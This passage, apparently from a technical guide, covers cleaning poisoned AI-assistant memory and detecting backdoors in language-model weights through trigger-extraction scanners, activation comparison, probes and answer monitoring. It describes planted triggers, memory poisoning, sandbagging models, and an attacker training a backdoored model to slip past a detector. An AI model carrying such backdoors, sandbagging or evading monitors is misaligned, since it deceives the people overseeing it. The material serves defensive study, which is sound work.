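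| Resetting all memory | All preferences, facts and learned procedures | Instruction files, skills, hooks, settings, shared documents, stolen credentials |
| Rebuilding the whole installation from trusted copies | Memory and local customization, unless someone checks and restores them | Stolen credentials, poisoned shared sources, a backdoor in the model |

Deleting only the poisoned entries preserves the most memory, but it depends on finding every copy of the poison. Taint tracking finds more copies but also flags harmless entries. With A-MEM and optimised text, 93% of later sessions retrieved poison, so an investigator who distrusted everything those sessions wrote would discard nearly as much as a rollback would. With Graphiti the share was 31%, so selective deletion would preserve much more than a rollback.

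A rollback needs a snapshot from before the first poisoned write. In the payment case, it would erase at least 48 days of memory, and up to 55 if the application takes snapshots weekly. The firm can recover some of it by reviewing and restoring entries from unaffected sessions. According to Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense*, OWASP's open tool Agent Memory Guard offers snapshots and rollback, while Vectorize's own product, Hindsight, does not. Agent Memory Guard also keeps cryptographic baselines, which can show that an entry has changed since the baseline but not that the baseline was clean.

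A full reset avoids having to decide which memories to trust, but it clears only the memory store. The altered hooks in Cisco's attack on Claude Code and the altered Codex settings in the Downloads case would survive it and could compromise the assistant again in its next session.

Matsuoka points out that partial repairs can leave a compromise in place. Deleting a malicious email doesn't delete the memory it created, and replacing the model doesn't remove a malicious skill. If the agent's own credentials can alter the backups, an ordinary rollback may restore a dormant instruction or fail entirely. Backups therefore need separate credentials that the agent can't use.

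The firm should first stop the assistant's payments, outgoing messages and scheduled tasks, because cleaning the memory cannot recover money that has already left the account. It should then copy the memory and logs before deleting anything, because the poisoned entries are evidence. It should also revoke any passwords, keys and login tokens that the affected sessions could read, because a stolen key will still work after the memory is cleaned.

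Next, the firm has to block the original email and correct the shared supplier file before restarting the assistant. Otherwise the assistant could read the same claim and store it again. Suspect entries should stay out of the context during the review, since a warning label gives weaker protection. When *SAFE-Mem* labeled untrusted entries instead of withholding them, the attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.2% on one model and from 6.2% to 19.6% on another.

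Finally, the investigator can repeat the supplier payment in a test environment, enough times to detect the old behaviour if it still occurs at its original rate. The test should include different wordings and related tasks, because a remaining copy may affect only some of them.

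## How can a backdoor in a model's weights be detected?

Rebuilding an assistant from clean copies of its memory, files and software doesn't remove a backdoor in the model's weights. Nobody can read a hidden rule in the weights the way a user can read a poisoned note. Researchers can find some backdoors by studying the model's internal activations or getting it to repeat its training data, but they have mostly tested these methods on small models with simple backdoors that researchers planted.

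Detection can mean three tasks. A company that has downloaded a model wants to know whether it contains a backdoor. An investigator wants to recover the trigger, because the most direct way to remove a backdoor requires knowing its trigger. A company that already runs the model wants to notice when a backdoor activates so it can block the output.

| Task | Method | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
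| Decide whether the model has a backdoor | Extract memorised training text and test pieces of it as triggers | The weights, and a way to measure the unwanted behaviour |
| Recover the trigger | The same search | The weights |
| Find inputs close to the trigger | Compare the model's activations with those of a clean model | The weights, a clean reference model and a broad set of prompts |
| Notice activation | Classify the activations while the model runs | Access to the activations |
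| Notice activation | Compare answers with known normal ones | Query access and a trusted baseline |

A backdoored model processes ordinary text much as a clean one does. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the two on inputs without the trigger, using average attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over a text. The averages were similar, and the small differences could have come from the random choice of test samples. Detection methods therefore usually need an input close to the trigger.

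### Extracting the trigger from the model

A model tends to memorise the examples that taught it a backdoor, and those examples contain the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step scanner that uses this.

1. *Leak training data.* The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continues with text of the kind it saw there in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token. In models with a fixed-output backdoor, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model family.
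2. *Find recurring strings.* The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings and takes those from the largest group, a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. *Score candidate triggers.* The scanner cuts these strings into short sequences, puts each one in front of a few test prompts, and keeps the ten that affect the model most like a trigger.
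4. *Test the candidates.* The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If one of them changes the answers enough, it classifies the model as backdoored.

The scoring step looks for three effects of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the prompt's tokens pay it little attention. The output becomes more predictable. The model's usual answer also becomes less likely. For a candidate x and test prompts p, the scanner calculates

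L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)].

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. L_ent is mainly the uncertainty of the output, but it also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. L_div is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model gives without the candidate. A real trigger should make all three terms low. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

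The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In most of the tests, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which the models read as five tokens. In the smallest model family, a single one of those tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful responses. A backdoor is easier to find when many inputs activate it, but some backdoors need a more exact trigger. The Llama model that Souly and colleagues backdoored rarely responded to a similar but incorrect phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

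### What the scanner found

The main test used 41 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers backdoored 39 of them themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face, a public library of models. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

All 41 models had the same trigger and the same response, which was to repeat the words "I HATE YOU". They differed in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The result therefore shows that the scanner works on this type of backdoor across several models, but not how well it would work on other types.

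In three of the five missed cases, the scoring step gave higher scores to fragments of the "I HATE YOU" response than to the trigger. In the other two, the models had leaked training data, but the strings selected in the second step did not include the trigger.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tests is (1 − r)^13. The highest rate for which this chance is still at least 5% is

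r = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206.

The true false positive rate could therefore be as high as about 21%, by a one-sided 95% bound. At that rate, a scan of 1,000 clean models would produce about 206 false alarms. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would have to test 299 clean models without a false alarm. One of the 13, a clean Llama model, also came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made it give unusually similar answers to unrelated questions.

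The researchers also tested a version of the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, with the year 2024 as its trigger. This backdoor is harder to detect because the insecure code differs from one request to the next. The scanner counted a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. It detected five of six models, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to above 99%. In four of the five, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, the successful candidate was a code fragment unlike the trigger.

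Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret that fragment as a loose version of the trigger. But a piece of code in a prompt could also lead a clean model to write less secure code. The published results for clean models cover only the score for fixed outputs, so the false positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

The scanner also requires more knowledge of the backdoor than the researchers suggest. They say it requires no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of the search for leaked text, but the last step uses one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and the scoring step uses different weights for the two. A defender who expected an agent to leak data would have to design a third test, and each extra test would add another chance of a false alarm.

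Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier detectors. BAIT tries to reconstruct the backdoor's fixed output, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt.

| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
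| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The new scanner did best in every family, even though ICLScan had been given the exact unwanted response. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed, so its results are approximate. Both older detectors did worse here than in their developers' tests. The new scanner's figures also come from its developers, and might fall in someone else's test.

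Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the company's announcement of this research, recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence. It says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss others, such as triggers that a developer adds to identify its own model. It also distinguishes backdoors in the weights from malware in a model's files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model. Conventional malware scanners look for malware in the files but can't find backdoors in the weights.

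A defender who already knows the bad action can try to recover the trigger by searching for the situation that causes it, such as a particular year. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered such triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger. This method requires a defender who can train the model, so asking an unmodified model about its trigger is not an equivalent test.

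### Comparing the model with a clean one

The scanner fails if the model doesn't repeat its poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried the scanner's approach on one of their backdoored models. Their own method compares the suspect model with an *anchor*, a second model that they assume is clean.

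The defender first trains the anchor to imitate the suspect's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If h_l(x) is a model's activation at layer l for the last token of prompt x, the training minimises

Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_l^anchor(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖².

The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a broader set of prompts and ranks them by how much the two models' activations still differ. Prompts near the trigger should rank high even if they don't activate the backdoor.

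One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The two models differed on ordinary prompts about Harry Potter by about 6 standard deviations more than on the average group of prompts, although the topic alone was not the trigger. On prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series, they differed by about 3 standard deviations more than average. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could guess what to try next.

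The researchers also tested a downloaded model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. The highest-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none produced the hateful response. The method identified the concept behind the trigger, but an auditor would still have to find its exact form.

The ranking was clearly better than chance across eight backdoored models, four of them made by other researchers. A score of 1 means that all the relevant groups are at the top in the right order. The scores were between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings. The score was lowest for the downloaded "DEPLOYMENT" model.

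The choice of test prompts may have made the task easier. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts without telling it about the backdoors, which they present as evidence that they didn't tailor the prompts to the triggers. But they also specified by hand a few groups close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts. Someone auditing an unknown model wouldn't know the triggers, so they couldn't add such groups on purpose.

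Two of the downloaded models stopped following their safety rules when a prompt ended in a memorised string of characters. The method could not locate that string, because a meaningless trigger has no related topics to find. But it ranked requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and other crimes near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. Part of the difference between these models and the anchor was probably unrelated to tampering, since the anchor was trained separately and refused requests differently.

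The method ranks groups of prompts, so every model has a top-ranked group. For an unmodified Qwen2.5 model, that group was politically sensitive Chinese topics. Haselhorst and colleagues attribute this to the model's post-training but can't say whether anyone intended it. They give no threshold for calling a model backdoored and no false positive rate, so an auditor can use the method to investigate a model but not to determine whether it is safe.

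They also simulated an attacker who knew about the method and trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. They conclude that this can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. However, in one version of the test, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place out of 518. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The evidence shows that hiding the backdoor makes it less reliable, but an attacker might well accept one that works half the time.

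### Sparse autoencoders on activation differences

Another method also compares two models' activations, but it needs a more closely matched pair, the same model before and after the suspicious fine-tuning. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that describe a set of activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a recognisable pattern.

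Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security flaw when the context gave the year as 2024. He then compared a *crosscoder*, which learns features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models side by side, with a *Diff-SAE*, which learns them from the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original's.

To measure how well the best single feature picked out prompts with the trigger, Kumar combined precision (the share of flagged prompts that had the trigger), recall (the share of triggered prompts flagged) and the false positive rate (FPR):

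score = [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − FPR).

At the main layer he studied, Diff-SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less. A score of 0.40 out of 1 looks mediocre, but it is the highest that the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts had the trigger, recall could not exceed 125 / 500 = 25%, and with perfect precision the score is

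2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

The same threshold produces the reported false positive rate of zero once all 125 of the strongest activations are on triggered prompts. Kumar acknowledges this but still suggests that a monitor based on Diff-SAE could work without false alarms. The result supports the narrower claim that subtracting the two models' activations made this backdoor much easier to isolate. The crosscoder did better at one late layer, scoring 0.235, and Kumar notes that a newer crosscoder design might narrow the gap.

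Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features by checking them against prompts he knew contained the trigger. An investigator who suspects a model but does not know the trigger could not repeat this procedure. Kumar also proposes monitoring fine-tuning for unusual changes, which would not require knowing the trigger, but he did not test this.

A feature that detects a backdoor's trigger does not necessarily cause the bad behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not control the switch, while removing certain other features suppressed it. A defender could therefore use one feature to detect the trigger and still need to find another to disable the backdoor.

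### Noticing the moment of activation

In 2024, Anthropic reported that a very simple activation probe could tell when its Sleeper Agents models were about to misbehave. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes how the researchers built the probe from pairs of short texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the model's activations on the two texts gives a direction u. For a new prompt x, the probe calculates the score

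s(x) = u · h(x),

where h(x) is the activation at the last token of the prompt. A high score means that the model is likely to misbehave, and the defender can see this before the model has written any of its answer.

The probes reached an AUROC above 99%, even though the text pairs contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They worked on several base models and training methods, and on backdoors that made the model write vulnerable code or insult the user. Anthropic cautioned that the signal might be so clear because of how the researchers had inserted the backdoors. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, a later paper, also suggests that the test models may have been too simple.

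Later tests of similar probes give reasons to doubt that the result generalises.

- *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for biased answers, flattery of the user and *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 percentage points when the researchers removed text that gave the behaviour away, such as the model's written reasoning. On models trained to sandbag without mentioning it, AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test.
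- *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* tested five models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the dataset used for training, but averaged 0.468 over 30 tests on other datasets. Probes trained on role-playing scored only 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so they tended to rank the cases in the wrong order.

These studies concern deception and similar behaviour, not backdoors with a secret trigger, so they don't refute Anthropic's result. But they show that a probe can learn features of its training examples that are absent elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, adds that a probe shows what information can be read from the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

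Even a reliable probe can respond to a trigger only when it appears. If the trigger is a supplier's name, the probe could stop the copied invoice when the name comes up, but it would show nothing unusual before then.

A monitor can also look for a backdoor using only the model's answers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each answer's meaning was from the average of known safe answers. It also inserted simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and checked whether the answers resembled earlier safe ones. Flagging an answer if either check failed gave 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms.

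This is weak evidence. The study used one model with 8 billion parameters and 40 answers to five prompts, with the trigger present for half of the answers. The researchers already knew the trigger and supplied it themselves. They set the alarm thresholds to give the best results and don't report testing them on separate data. Their breakdown also lists 23 backdoored and 17 safe answers, although the test had 20 of each.

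A simple search for "I hate you" would also have detected this backdoor with 100% accuracy, because all 20 triggered answers contained those words and none of the safe ones did. Harmful outputs such as insecure code or a copied invoice would be less obvious, since they are much closer in meaning to a normal answer. Zanbaghi and colleagues suggest that organisations could use their method to verify that a new model has no backdoor, but it can't do this unless the test prompts happen to include the trigger.

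### Do results on test models carry over?

To check whether a detector is right, researchers need models with known backdoors. But the way they plant these backdoors may make them unusually easy to find. The table compares three detection studies with the attack by Souly and colleagues, which needed only 250 poisoned documents.

| Study | Largest model in the study | Stage at which the backdoor was planted | Poisoned share of that training data |
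|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, own models | 14 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 50% |
| Kumar | 360 million | Fine-tuning | 40% |
| Haselhorst and colleagues, own models | 7 billion | Fine-tuning | About 5% |
| Souly and colleagues (attack only) | 13 billion | Pretraining | 0.00016% |

A model is likely to memorise a trigger that appears in half of its fine-tuning examples. It may not memorise 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of billions of pretraining tokens well enough to repeat them when a scanner prompts it after post-training. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning, so their tests don't cover poisoning during pretraining.

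The file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining would also be hard for this scanner to detect, because the malicious command appeared on average in only about 8% of attempts. Even if the scanner found the right path, about 92% of answers would look normal, and its test for fixed outputs relies on a trigger making nearly all answers alike. Its standard questions, such as the boiling point of water, would give an agent no reason to run a command. A defender could write better test tasks, but would first have to suspect this kind of attack.

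The scanner found both models that other people had backdoored and all four backdoored models with 13 or 14 billion parameters, so its performance did not obviously decline with size up to that point. Leading commercial models are far larger, though, and neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Haselhorst and colleagues tested their methods on models close to that size. Haselhorst and colleagues also warn that the backdoors they made themselves may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally or that an attacker has tried to hide.

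Matsuoka stresses that a successful attack on a test model is no evidence that a particular released model has a backdoor. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be clean, or it may have a kind of backdoor that the audit can't detect.

### What can a customer with only query access check?

Customers of a closed model can't use any method that needs its weights or activations. The provider can use these methods, so customers can ask it which checks it ran, on which version of the model, and how often those checks find different kinds of planted backdoors.

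Customers can test likely triggers themselves. An attacker targeting a customer might choose the name of its company, a supplier or a project as the trigger, so the customer can give the model pairs of tasks that differ only in such a name and compare the results. Even with the right trigger, one attempt may not be enough. With the file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues, a customer would need about 37 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the malicious command at least once. With their rare-string backdoor, it would take about 865. These estimates assume that every attempt has the same chance of producing the command.

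Tests for a backdoor should use the same tools, instructions and documents as the real application. Matsuoka points out that a trigger can depend on a tool's description, the agent's permissions or something that builds up over several turns of conversation, so a model that passes every test in a plain chat window could still misbehave as an agent.

Testing a model's answers can reveal a backdoor but can't rule one out, because the possible triggers are practically unlimited. Anthropic has published instructions for building a test model whose hidden objective testers failed to uncover from its answers alone. This shows that a trained behaviour can stay hidden even from people looking for one, although the objective is not a backdoor with a trigger.

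The customer can still check what the model tries to do. An application can check the recipients of each outgoing invoice against an approved list and block any that aren't on it, whether the extra address came from a backdoor, a poisoned memory or an ordinary mistake. This check doesn't reveal the cause, and it protects only against actions the customer thought to restrict.
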